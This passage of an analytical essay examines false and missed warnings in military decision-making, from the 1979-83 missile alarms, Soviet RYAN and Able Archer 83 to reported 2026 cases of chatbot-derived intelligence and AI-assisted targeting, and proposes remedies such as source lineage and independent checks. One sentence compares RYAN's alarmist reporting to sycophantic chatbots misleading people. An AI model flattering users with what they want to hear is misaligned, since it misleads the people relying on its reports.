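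Three days later the computers produced almost the same information, according to a White House memo written that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980). Some bomber crews started their engines, but this time commanders did not hold a threat assessment conference, the call in which they judge whether an attack may be under way. Commanders probably found the second alarm easier to recognise as false because of the first, but that experience could also have made them more likely to dismiss a real attack.

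Even accurate sensors could cause alarm. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, describes a March night when Soviet forces launched missiles from the Kuril Islands, which was not unusual. The launch was real, but commanders held a conference because they were unsure where one missile would land. Its possible paths included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter in 1980 that the automated parts of the warning system might sometimes produce misleading indications. According to Time, he also said there was no chance that ambiguous computer information would lead to irretrievable action. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) shows that he was relying on "human safeguards". But after three incidents in May and June, he called the situation "very serious".

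Brown's confidence fits the way these alarms ended. But people could catch the errors because the faults were in the computers and the sensors still worked. If a sensor had been wrong, they would have had less evidence to check the warning against.

### Five missiles over Russia

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's satellite warning system reported a missile launch from the United States, followed by four more. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the satellite's sensor. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, didn't know the cause but decided that the alarm was false.

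Keating describes this as a decision not to alert his superiors. Petrov later said that he did call them, but to report a malfunction. He said he had doubted that the United States would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and that he did not fully trust the new system.

Ground radars provided an independent check by finding no missiles, but Petrov had to make his judgement before they could do so. *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a declassified American report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, estimates that radars on the Soviet Union's borders gave about 13 minutes' warning of missiles launched from the United States. Newer satellites and long-range radars had raised this to about 30 minutes. The border radars would therefore have needed roughly another 17 minutes to confirm or contradict a satellite alarm.

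His reasoning was sensible, but it depended on an assumption about how the United States would attack. The 1979 NORAD alarm, which showed 1,400 missiles, would have seemed real by the same reasoning. American analysts had made a similar, mistaken assumption about Moscow before the Cuban missile crisis.

Petrov also went against the official view. For more than two years, Soviet leaders had been telling their intelligence officers that an American first strike was possible.

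### RYAN and the signs of a first strike

In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, head of the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, told a KGB conference that the new US administration was preparing for war. He made the search for signs of a nuclear attack the service's top priority. The programme became known as RYAN, from the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack".

The fullest American account of RYAN is the 1990 report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. Board members read hundreds of documents and held more than 75 interviews. They found that Andropov's planners had to send out their first instructions by November 1981, although the planners asked for more time. Some KGB officers abroad thought the rush had produced poorly conceived requirements.

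The fear behind the programme had some basis. NATO was about to deploy Pershing II missiles in West Germany, and Soviet planners calculated that these would cut their warning of a strike on Moscow to about eight minutes. But Warsaw Pact sources put the missile's range at 2,500 kilometres, when it was actually 1,800 kilometres, too short to reach Moscow from the planned bases.

The KGB's *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984) lists what officers were to look for. It covers politics, the armed forces, intelligence services, civil defence and the economy. These are some of its signs, with examples of ordinary events that could also produce them:

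| Sign in the KGB's catalogue | Possible ordinary cause |
|---|---|
| Many official cars parked at the White House | A crisis in another part of the world |
| Officials unexpectedly leave receptions at the same time | An urgent vote |
| Former presidents arrive in Washington | A state funeral |
| Transport aircraft carry large numbers of troops to Europe | An annual exercise |
| Units stay at high readiness "under the pretext" of an exercise | An exercise |

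The last sign is the most troubling, because someone who already suspects that an exercise is a pretext can't be reassured by learning that it is an exercise.

Many of the signs also shared causes. In October 1983 a bomb killed American marines in Beirut, and within days the United States invaded Grenada. Either event could have filled the White House car park, kept officials at work overnight and led them to cancel trips. A KGB officer might then have reported a dozen signs at once, all caused by an event that had nothing to do with the Soviet Union.

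The list had some logic, however. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, includes translated files from the Stasi, the East German security ministry that worked with the KGB on RYAN. By 1986 the catalogue had 292 indicators, and the Stasi believed it could watch 226 of them to some degree. In his commentary, Jones argues that the full list looks more rational than earlier, shortened versions. For example, RYAN's watchers had identified the aircraft that would carry the US president during a nuclear war.

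### A computer that scored the balance of power

The KGB also had a computer model, which the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board calls VRYAN. It came into service in 1979 and measured the "correlation of forces", a Soviet term for the overall balance of military, economic and political power. It reportedly used 40,000 weighted items of data, based on the factors that Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 employees kept the data up to date, and the Politburo, the Soviet Union's top leadership, received monthly reports from the model.

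The model fixed American power at 100 and scored Soviet power against it.

| Soviet score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe from an American first strike |
| 45 | The model's result by 1984 |
| 40 | The critical threshold |

If the score fell below 40, the KGB and the military would tell political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. The declassified report also contains a claim, its source redacted, that the Soviet Union would then attack first within a few weeks. But the board found no evidence that the Politburo had based plans on the model, or that the model was connected to any military plan. It could not establish how much the results influenced Soviet leaders.

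A score like this can't detect preparations for an attack, because it measures only relative strength. The KGB's analysts linked the two by assuming that a much stronger United States might be tempted to strike, so even peaceful American growth looked dangerous. If the score stood at 45, a 12.5% rise in American power would lower it to the threshold of 40, even if Soviet power stayed the same and neither side moved any missiles.

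The board suspected that leaders found the model credible because almost all of them had trained as engineers and because the model offered a number for something confusing. This is a plausible early example of trust in a precise machine score, but the evidence for it is indirect.

It is also unclear how much of the technology worked. *The Mythical War Scare of 1983* (Miles, 2021) notes that in October 1983 Vladimir Kryuchkov, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence, told the Stasi that "the central and fundamental decisions" about RYAN had yet to be made. In 1986 Warsaw Pact officials thought the technology still needed significant improvement. The Stasi's foreign intelligence chief, Markus Wolf, called RYAN a "burdensome waste of time".

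These accounts may describe different systems. The KGB could have had a working model of the balance of power while its system for processing agents' reports was unfinished. The model's location is also uncertain, because one informant placed a similar one in the Soviet defence ministry.

### Reporting signs that nobody believed

That informant was Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for British intelligence. He described RYAN as "a vicious circle of intelligence collection and assessment". Moscow asked for alarming information, officers abroad supplied it, and Moscow became more alarmed and asked for more.

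From February 1983, KGB stations in NATO countries had to report on RYAN every two weeks, even if they had found nothing. According to the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, none of the political officers in London who worked on these reports believed an attack was close. Two of them told their chief that Moscow was mistaken. They also thought their station was partly to blame, because it had sent alarmist reports to satisfy headquarters.

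Moscow's requests became stranger. It told its officers in London to watch banks, post offices and slaughterhouses, and its worldwide list included movements of jewellery and rare paintings. Officers also had to report blood drives, since a government expecting war might stock up on blood. When one officer sent in a story about a local campaign for blood donors, Moscow praised it as especially interesting.

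In March 1984 the KGB's London station took a story about a cruise missile exercise from a British newspaper and sent it to Moscow as a top-priority cable marked "of strategic importance", a format the station had not used for more than three years. KGB field reports did not usually name specific sources, so readers in Moscow could not easily tell that the information came from a newspaper. That month a junior officer also sent an urgent message after hearing a BBC report on cruise missiles.

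These reports could all be true and still be worthless as warnings. If officers in London would have sent the blood-donor story whether or not NATO was preparing to attack, the story had a likelihood ratio of 1 and was not evidence either way. Sycophantic chatbots can mislead people in a similar way, but in RYAN human officers chose the examples, some of which went into the programme's database.

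In August 1984 a deputy head of KGB foreign intelligence told Wolf that the indicators needed to be more precise and raised the problem of being deceived by them. Wolf wrote that analysts had to keep asking whether events "actually constitute a crisis or not". But Schaefer and colleagues found that monthly RYAN reports continued until April 1989, long after relations with the United States had improved. Officials apparently had no easy way to conclude that the programme was no longer needed.

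### Able Archer 83

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO held Able Archer, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. It was part of a larger series called Autumn Forge.

That year's exercise had new features that resembled the signs on the KGB's list. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) describes 170 flights that brought 19,000 American soldiers to Europe under radio silence during Autumn Forge. NATO tested new procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Its messages simulated a rise from normal readiness to a general alert, and some US aircraft taxied out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads.

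On 8 or 9 November, Moscow told KGB stations in Western Europe to report on an increased alert at American bases, although no such alert existed. Soviet aircraft flew more than 36 intelligence missions, significantly more than during earlier Able Archer exercises. Air forces in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert, and most other flights stopped from 4 to 10 November. According to the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, helicopters moved nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them.

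Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of US Air Forces in Europe, knew about part of this activity. When his commander asked whether they should raise the real alert level in response, Perroots said the evidence was insufficient and they should keep watching. The alert ended by 11 November.

The board thought Perroots had acted correctly, but "out of instinct, not informed guidance", because nobody had told him how worried Moscow might be. His decision not to respond to the Soviet alert was right if the alert was defensive, but it would have left his own forces less ready if the Soviets had been preparing to attack.

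American analysts started from the opposite belief to Moscow's. They knew that NATO did not intend to attack and found it hard to imagine that anyone thought otherwise. In a May 1984 estimate, they said they believed "strongly" that Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of imminent conflict, but admitted they were unsure how those leaders saw the United States and made decisions.

Where the analysts had no information on a Soviet unit's readiness, they also apparently assumed that it had not increased. Officials had made the same mistake with the missing photographs of Cuba in 1962.

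The board recommended that analysts describe each plausible explanation in full, estimate how likely it is, and state how much harm wrongly rejecting it would cause. Using this approach in 1984, analysts could have judged that Soviet fear was probably propaganda and still advised caution in case it was real.

### How close did war come?

Jones and colleagues argue that the war scare was real and that Perroots may have prevented something worse. The board concluded that the Soviets were "genuinely worried by Able Archer", and that at least some of their forces appeared to be preparing to strike first or counterattack. A CIA historical study (1997) also judged that seeing Soviet fears as genuine was closer to the truth than seeing them as propaganda. The National Security Archive (2018) has since published a secret speech in which Andropov warned of a "real risk" of war, along with Politburo-level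 warnings about NATO exercises.

Miles thinks the world was not close to war. East Germany's military knew the exercise's script beforehand and reported that the nuclear part did not reflect NATO's view of the real situation. The Czechoslovak report covered Able Archer in little more than a page. Several Soviet generals later denied that anyone had expected an attack. Soviet officers also listened every hour to a signal on NATO's nuclear release network and believed they would recognise a real order to fire. Such an order would have been much better evidence of an attack than anything on the RYAN list, because it was directly connected to a launch.

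Miles also points out that Perroots saw little unusual at the time and became more alarmed only years later, after learning of Gordievsky's reports. Even Gordievsky said that Soviet intelligence professionals did not take the warning system seriously.

Most of the observable evidence fits both views to some extent:

| What Soviet forces did | If leaders feared an attack | If they were watching a known exercise |
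|---|---|---|
| Asked KGB stations for signs of an attack | Expected | Expected, because RYAN already required it |
| Flew more intelligence missions than usual | Expected | Possible, because the exercise had new features |
| Put some air units on alert but kept most forces at normal readiness | Possible, to avoid provoking NATO | Expected |
| Moved nuclear weapons to air units | Expected | Less likely |

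The limited alert can support opposite conclusions. The 1984 estimate treated it as proof that Moscow didn't expect an attack, but some intelligence officials later told the board that careful defensive preparations might look exactly the same. The strongest evidence that Moscow did fear an attack is the movement of nuclear weapons, although Miles says the evidence doesn't show that crews loaded live weapons onto aircraft.

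Neither side's sources are fully reliable. The generals were speaking years later and may have wanted to seem calm. One of them, asked repeatedly about Able Archer, said he didn't understand the interest in that particular exercise. But as the National Security Archive notes, Soviet analysts had known it as Autumn Forge 83, so some witnesses may not have connected the name with the events. The board chose to treat many unusual Soviet actions as one pattern instead of explaining each separately. This can reveal connections that other analysts have missed, but it can also create false patterns. The board said that the depth of Soviet concern was hard to gauge and that it did not intend its account as the final word.

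There is fairly strong evidence that some Soviet leaders feared a first strike, but only weak evidence that they came close to launching one. The evidence that a computer played a part in the crisis is weaker still, because nobody has published a RYAN report from November 1983. RYAN is better evidence of how an organisation can fill a warning system with reports its own officers doubt.

### Correct data aboard the USS Vincennes

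On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The crew mistook the plane, an Airbus climbing on a scheduled flight to Dubai, for an Iranian F-14 fighter diving towards the ship.

The ship's Aegis combat system had the correct altitude. Recorded data recovered by the US Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, showed that the aircraft climbed throughout and transmitted a code used by civilian aircraft. Crew members nevertheless reported that it was descending and had sent a military code. The inquiry attributed these mistakes to stress and to crew members who expected an attack and unconsciously distorted the data.

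The crew of the Vincennes had reasons to expect an attack. The ship was already fighting Iranian gunboats, and the aircraft had taken off from an airport that the Iranian military also used. The crew radioed warnings to the aircraft but got no answer. That silence was weak evidence of hostility, since an airline pilot might not have realised that the warnings were for him. The captain had only a few minutes to decide whether to fire.

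Aegis held information that should have shown the crew that the aircraft was an airliner, but it did not give them a clear conclusion to reject. Its large displays didn't show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so someone had to compare successive altitude readings in the middle of a battle. Kahn and colleagues treat the case as algorithm aversion, which goes further than the recorded data support.

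The better lesson is therefore about how people read data under pressure. A warning such as "climbing, civilian code" might have helped by drawing attention to the two facts that contradicted the crew's belief. The captain of a nearby American frigate, USS Sides, could also have provided an independent check, as he was tracking the same aircraft and had concluded that it was not a threat.

### The attack Israel's sensors did not stop

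A failure to raise an alarm is harder to notice than a false alarm, because nothing prompts anyone to investigate. On 7 October 2023 Hamas, the armed group that governed Gaza, led an attack on southern Israel in which about 1,200 people died and about 250 were taken hostage. Two years earlier Israel had completed a barrier around Gaza equipped with cameras, radar, underground sensors and remote-controlled guns.

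The Israeli military published the main findings of its inquiries into the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 in February 2025, and the security agency Shin Bet published a summary of its inquiry in March. Both described technological failures and mistaken beliefs.

They found that Israel had relied too heavily on the barrier and on receiving intelligence in time to send reinforcements. Few troops were at the border that morning. Hamas used drones to disable Israel's cameras and remote-controlled guns, so commanders could not see much of the border as Hamas broke through the fence in many places.

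The findings on what Israeli officials believed about Hamas explain more of the missed warning. Military intelligence thought that Hamas was deterred and did not want a large war. Planners expected an invasion to cross the border at eight points at most, but Hamas had prepared more than 60 routes. Israeli intelligence had obtained a Hamas plan for a large attack, but officers judged that the group could not carry it out.

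Signs also appeared the night before the attack, when Hamas members activated Israeli SIM cards in their phones. Sensors had provided part of a warning, but the officers who discussed this and other signs discounted them in favor of less alarming explanations.

The two failures reinforced each other. Relying on sensors seemed safe because officers believed Hamas was deterred, and their faith in the barrier made being wrong about Hamas seem less dangerous. That faith led them to underestimate the harm a missed attack would do, so they waited for stronger evidence than the earlier rule for acting on a warning called for.

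Brenner describes a similar failure in 1973, when Israel's military intelligence chief was certain that Egypt would not risk crossing the Suez Canal, despite ample evidence that it intended to. He argues that AI can't overcome closed minds. That seems right if officers can ignore its output as easily as they ignored the Hamas plan. But software could at least have shown the SIM cards and the plan side by side and prompted officers to consider what else would explain both. It is impossible to know whether that would have changed anyone's mind in the few hours available.

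Both organisations were investigating their own failures, so they had reasons to be selective. Shin Bet, for instance, also blamed government policies that had allowed Hamas to build up its forces.

### Learning from a handful of cases

Miles notes that there are so few nuclear crises to study that reinterpreting one can change how researchers understand them all. Important records also remain secret, including almost all the intercepted communications in the advisory board's report and many Soviet files. Researchers have since questioned the famous story that Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, received a call at 3 a.m. about the 1979 alarm.

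The known cases aren't a random sample either. The public has heard of Petrov because no war followed and he lived to describe what he did. If a false alarm had led to a nuclear war, there might be nobody left to study it, so the surviving cases may make human checks look more reliable than they are. But operators have probably also dismissed many false alarms within seconds without anyone writing about them, and leaving those out makes warning systems seem more dangerous than they are.

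The four false missile alarms of November 1979, June 1980 and September 1983 all ended peacefully, but four cases are too few to show how likely such alarms were to lead to war. If each had carried a 20% chance of war, all four would still have ended peacefully about 41% of the time (0.8⁴). The true risk was probably much lower, because commanders could check the sensors and had no political reason to expect an attack at that moment.

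The Vincennes shootdown and the October attack became known because so many people died. No one has a list of the times a crew read the altitude correctly under fire, or an officer took a faint warning sign seriously and stopped an attack. Without one, these cases can show how errors happened, but not whether people more often trust machines too much or too little.

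## Reported cases since 2023

Official inquiries published findings on the Vincennes and the October 2023 attack. For cases involving newer AI, the public has to rely mostly on journalists and their unnamed sources. The case most like a false warning involves a Chinese ship.

### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the US war with Iran, an intelligence report circulating in the US military claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (CNN, 18 September) that the claim was wrong and had come from a chatbot.

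Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) describes the events as CNN reported them. An analyst at a special operations command gave a chatbot some intelligence from US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii about the ship's manifest, the list of goods on board. The chatbot combined open sources with secret signals intelligence, such as intercepted communications, and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report and sent it out.

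Armed personnel prepared to board the ship, and military aircraft took off. Shortly before the operation, officials examined the report more closely, learned that AI had helped produce it and found the chatbot's mistake. The military then called off the boarding, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

The analyst's first use of AI produced a false claim, and the second made the claim harder to doubt by putting it in the standard format, which suggested that somebody had already checked it. An officer who received a chatbot transcript would probably have asked whether anyone had checked it. The report also matched what its readers feared. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* notes that the war had started over Washington's vow to keep nuclear weapons from Tehran, so a shipment of nuclear components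 to the region would have seemed plausible.

CNN couldn't establish which chatbot the analyst used, or whether it was a commercial or government product. Public chatbots can't search classified databases, so the analyst probably used a system on a government network, or else pasted secret material into one outside it. The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* mentions the GenAI.mil portal but says it isn't clear whether that was the tool. The portal was approved only for unclassified information at its launch. A former senior US official told CNN that the government's internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff", so the difference may not matter much.

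CNN also couldn't find out what the ship was really carrying. Perfil's *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino* adds that the ship's name and the exact date are not public. The nature of the mistake is unclear too. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* writes that the chatbot invented details of the cargo, but CNN's sources said only that it misidentified the material. Several errors would fit that description, as these invented examples show:

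| Possible error | Example | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Misread item | The chatbot confuses the part number of a water pump with that of a centrifuge part | Reading the manifest |
| Wrong ship | It merges the records of two ships with similar names | Comparing the ships' registration numbers |
| Unsupported inference | It assumes that vacuum pumps are for enriching uranium | Asking a specialist who else buys such pumps |
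| Invented detail | It mentions components that appear in no source | Searching the sources for them |

The unsupported inference would be the hardest to catch, because every source would be genuine and the manifest really would list vacuum pumps.

Nobody has said publicly who caught the mistake. Perfil reports that officials went back to the original data and found inconsistencies, while other accounts say only that they looked at the report more closely. A rule may have required someone to check the evidence before any boarding, in which case the safeguard worked, though very late, or the United States may just have been lucky that one officer was curious.

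The account comes from four unnamed people. Two described armed personnel preparing to board, according to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, and Perfil reports others confirmed the aircraft were in the air. If all four heard about the case in the same briefing, they count as one source.

The phrase "almost started a war" is one source's judgement, and outlets disagree about which source said it. The Straits Times attributes it to the same source who called the report "entirely false", while TechRadar attributes it to a different one. Perfil points out that there is too little public evidence to say whether the boarding would have led to a clash.

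An older case suggests that people can make this mistake without AI, and that it need not lead to war. In 1993 US intelligence concluded that the Chinese container ship Yinhe was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American forces followed the ship for weeks, until an inspection in a Saudi port found no such chemicals. China protested angrily, but the dispute remained diplomatic. A surprise boarding by armed troops during a war would have been more dangerous than an agreed inspection.

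Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon did not answer CNN's questions, and US Central Command did not immediately answer questions from the news agency AFP. No confirmation or denial seems to have appeared by early October 2026. The main political response is a letter to President Trump from two senior House Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia. They cite the ship as an example of AI misuse and ask for a closed briefing by 11 November, according to FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*. The letter is mainly about Trump's own use of chatbots and adds no new evidence about the ship.

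### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran. More than 150 people died, including at least 123 children, according to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*.

The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, and the main US targeting database still listed the site as military. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* reports that commercial satellite images showed walls between the school and the compound by 2017, and a football pitch and children's play markings in 2018. In 2019 an American analyst recorded changes at the site, but in a system that wasn't connected to the targeting database. Staff reviewed the building again in later years and still did not correct the listing.

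All these failures could have happened without AI. The Free Press Journal cites a New York Times report that targeting officials used satellite images about seven years old, which did not show the school. Commercial images already showed it by about 2019, so military images from that time should have shown it too. Either the military's images were older than reported or less detailed than the commercial ones, or somebody missed signs of the school.

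Most of what the public knows about AI's part in the strike comes from Bloomberg, which spoke to more than two dozen current and former officials. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that, according to these officials, some staff at US Central Command had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to detect outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Maven did not do so for the school, but there is no evidence that it malfunctioned or chose the target by itself. Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it.

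If the officials are right, staff made an error of omission by taking the lack of an alert as a sign that the listing was sound. Like the missing photographs of Cuba, the lack of an alert gave no reassurance unless the software checked how old a record was.

After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. An unnamed person told Bloomberg that these had already found some anomalies. The functions might have caught the mistake at Minab if they had compared the listing with recent images, but they could have used the 2019 note only if someone had connected the two databases.

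AI may also have contributed by speeding up the work, even without making an error. In the first 24 hours, US forces struck a target every 86 seconds on average. Preparing target lists used to take hours, but Maven helped staff do much of that work in minutes. An officer with another hour might have looked at a recent picture of the school. However, the Trump administration had ordered the rapid assault, and the Pentagon had cut the teams that assess risks to civilians, none of whose members reviewed the site.

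Sources quoted in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people. The military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, but the compound was a fixed site that had probably been on a list compiled over decades. This fits Bloomberg's account, because a target from an old list could still have passed through Maven before the strike.

Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, he also said that targeting had declined as a career, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to do it. If so, the military was using software to speed up targeting while it was running short of the people best able to notice what the software missed.

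The Pentagon's findings remain mostly secret. In July CNN reported that the military had delayed a review of the intelligence behind the strike, and the results of a separate investigation begun in March were still unpublished, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Military Times notes that officials had still not said whether a person had verified the target. A UN fact-finding mission later found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. That finding doesn't establish what the software did.

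### Lavender and Gospel

The dispute over Israel's AI systems in Gaza is about how carefully people checked the systems' recommendations. Gospel recommends buildings to strike. The Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Lavender rates how likely a person is to belong to an armed group.

In April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call published the accounts of six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said the AI system Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. One said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm the target was a man. They said the army had approved wide use of the system after a check of several hundred names found it about 90% accurate.

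If Lavender was 90% accurate across all 37,000 people it marked, it wrongly marked about 3,700. Checking whether a target was male would catch any women among those 3,700 but none of the men, so it would not test for the errors Lavender was likely to make.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict who is one. It said the system was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently to confirm that it met legal and military requirements. Kahn and colleagues also doubt the early reports that the checks were so short.

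These accounts conflict, but each could be partly true. The military described its rules, while the officers gave accounts of what they did. A final approval may also take 20 seconds because someone else has already spent hours on the file. Logs showing who opened each file, for how long and how often they rejected a recommendation could settle much of the dispute, but none are public.

Even if the officers were right, their experience may not apply to strategic warning. They were approving thousands of targets in a war that had already begun. A government that receives a single alarming assessment about a rival has more reason to question it, although the officials who prepared to board the Chinese ship were slow to do so.

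### Which rules applied

American intelligence analysts already have rules that could have exposed the ship report's weakness. Intelligence Community Directive 203 sets standards for analysis, and Directive 206 sets standards for citing sources.

| Directive | What analysts must do | What this would mean for the ship report |
|---|---|---|
| 203 | Describe the quality of sources and methods | State that a chatbot had identified the cargo |
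| 203 | Explain uncertainty | State how likely the identification was to be right, and why |
| 203 | Separate evidence from judgement | Give the manifest's own wording and mark "nuclear components" as an inference |
| 203 | Consider alternatives | List ordinary uses for the same goods |
| 206 | Cite sources so that readers can trace them | Identify the manifest and the intercepts |

The report is secret, so it's impossible to know which of these it included. Special Operations Command is not one of the 18 organisations the directives are written for, although the Defense Department tells its own all-source analysts to follow the same analytic standards. The analyst may also have considered this a quick report rather than a finished assessment.

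Both directives took roughly their present form in 2015, years before chatbots. A sensible reading of "methods" would include a chatbot, but analysts may not read it that way. Officials familiar with the government's AI systems told CNN that there is no single standard for checking the systems' output.

Language models can also follow the wording of these rules without serving their purpose. Directive 203 defines "likely" as a probability of 55% to 80% and "very likely" as 80% to 95%. A model can easily put "very likely" in the right place in a report, but the phrase is only useful if there is evidence for that probability. Similarly, a citation to the manifest doesn't show that the manifest supports the claim.

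Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, would have made little difference in these cases. A raid by armed troops acting on a false document involves no autonomous weapon. The Minab strike probably raised no problem under the directive either, because people approved the target and launched the missiles. Neither this directive nor the directives on analysis, which cover how staff write reports, require a commander to verify a machine's claim before acting on it. A source familiar with military policy told CNN that, for targeting, there is "no real guidance" on how a human in the loop will prevent civilian deaths.

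The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy comes closer to addressing this kind of error. The United States launched it in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. It covers decision-support systems as well as weapons. Endorsing states agree to test their systems for clearly defined uses and to train personnel to understand the systems' limits and reduce automation bias. An analyst trained to verify a chatbot's reading of a manifest might have stopped the error at the start. But the declaration isn't legally binding, and it has no inspectors to check whether states comply.

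### Remedies tested against the ship case

An "AI-assisted" label would have told the report's first readers that AI had helped produce it, which officials apparently learned only just before the boarding. Some NGA products already carry such labels. But labels become less useful as AI becomes more common, because readers will stop noticing a label that appears on almost every report. TechRadar reports that more than 1.3 million people used GenAI.mil in its first five months.

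A better label would state what the AI did. Officers needn't worry much about the label "AI formatted this report", but they should stop a boarding if it reads "a chatbot identified the cargo and no specialist has checked it". Software could add the label automatically, without relying on the analyst. According to TechRadar, it's unclear whether the analyst knew that the chatbot had made a mistake. Labels could also lead officers to dismiss correct reports, and the experiments give only weak evidence that warnings help readers catch more errors.

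A record of source lineage, showing where each claim came from and how it changed, would probably have helped more. For the ship, it might have shown the manifest entry, the chatbot's interpretation, the intercepts and the final text. A reader could then have seen whether the word "nuclear" appeared in any source or only after the chatbot's work.

Secrecy makes this difficult because a commander's staff may not be cleared to read the intercepts. The record could still list an intercept and an office that can confirm its contents. The record also matters for any later inquiry. According to FedScoop, the National Archives tells agencies to keep records of their AI use and its results when they rely on them for decisions, but lets each agency judge when that applies.

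Lineage also helps after someone finds an error. The ship report circulated widely, so other staffs may have copied its claim into briefings and databases and set off circular reporting. It is unclear from the published accounts whether the military withdrew the report. A lineage record would let the military find every document that relied on the claim. Such a record might also have shown the staff preparing the Minab strike when the listing was last updated, but not the contrary note in the unconnected system.

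An independent check before the use of force could catch most of the errors the chatbot might have made. Someone who had not seen its answer could read the manifest, and a specialist in nuclear equipment could list other uses for the goods. A second chatbot would be a weaker check. Head Topics' *AI Chatbot Error Nearly Sparked US-China Military Standoff Over Ship* summarises an argument that US agencies will probably rely on the same underlying models and overlapping data. Part of the argument concerns the 2011 decision to raid Osama bin Laden's compound. President Obama's advisers had seen much the same intelligence but disagreed about whether bin Laden was there. An AI system that merged their views into a single figure, such as 63.7%, would have hidden that disagreement from Obama.

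Staff can't check everything this thoroughly. Suppose a command issues 10,000 AI-assisted reports a year, and 1% contain a serious error. If a full check takes two hours, checking them all would take 20,000 hours, or a year's full-time work for about ten people. Checking only the 200 reports that might lead to the use of force would take 400 hours. But if serious errors were spread evenly across all the reports, about 98 of the 100 would remain in the files, where later analysts and chatbots could find them. Lineage and independent checks therefore work best together.

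Staff probably had more time with the ship than Petrov had in 1983. A cargo ship travelling at 15 knots covers 360 nautical miles a day, so staff usually have hours or days to check a claim about it. They may have had less if the ship was close to an Iranian port, but CNN did not report where it was going. The military could also have followed the ship or asked for an inspection in port, as it did with the Yinhe.

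Some commanders might still board on uncertain evidence. If a wrongful boarding would do five times as much harm as letting the cargo through, they should board only if they are more than 83% sure the ship is carrying nuclear components to Iran. If they thought letting the components through would be five times worse than a wrongful boarding, the threshold would fall to 17%. An honest description of the evidence can keep commanders from using a false probability, even if they still disagree about which mistake is worse.

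### The case for moving fast

Supporters of rapid adoption can point to benefits in the same war. Seck (2026), in *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury*, reports Lieutenant General Michael Conley's testimony to a Senate committee in May 2026. Conley, head of Air Force Special Operations Command, said that a system using AI to collect and pass on intelligence had from the first day helped drones and crewed aircraft avoid Iranian threats. His claim comes without published figures, but it is plausible, since a pilot who avoids a threat that isn't there loses only some time and fuel.

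Supporters also argue that slow adoption has its own dangers. A Pentagon official told reporters that the aim was to help troops identify and strike targets more quickly, according to Manila Bulletin's *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026). In May 2026, Trump called off the signing of an executive order on AI, saying he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. Speed matters when missiles are in the air or a target is about to move, but it is a much weaker argument for skipping checks on a merchant ship.

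Officials at Special Operations Command instead described AI as something that could give troops more time for other work. Used this way, AI would make checking easier, because an analyst who saves three hours on routine formatting can spend one of them reading the manifest.

In Fortune (2026), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, answered critics who fear recklessness by saying that the public often underestimates how cautiously the US military approaches new technology. She said commanders want their missions to succeed, which includes not hitting the wrong targets. Horowitz makes a similar argument about leaders' self-interest. The ship case partly supports this argument, because officials checked before anyone boarded. But self-interest did not protect the school in Minab, perhaps because commanders who want accurate targets can believe the software has already ensured accuracy.

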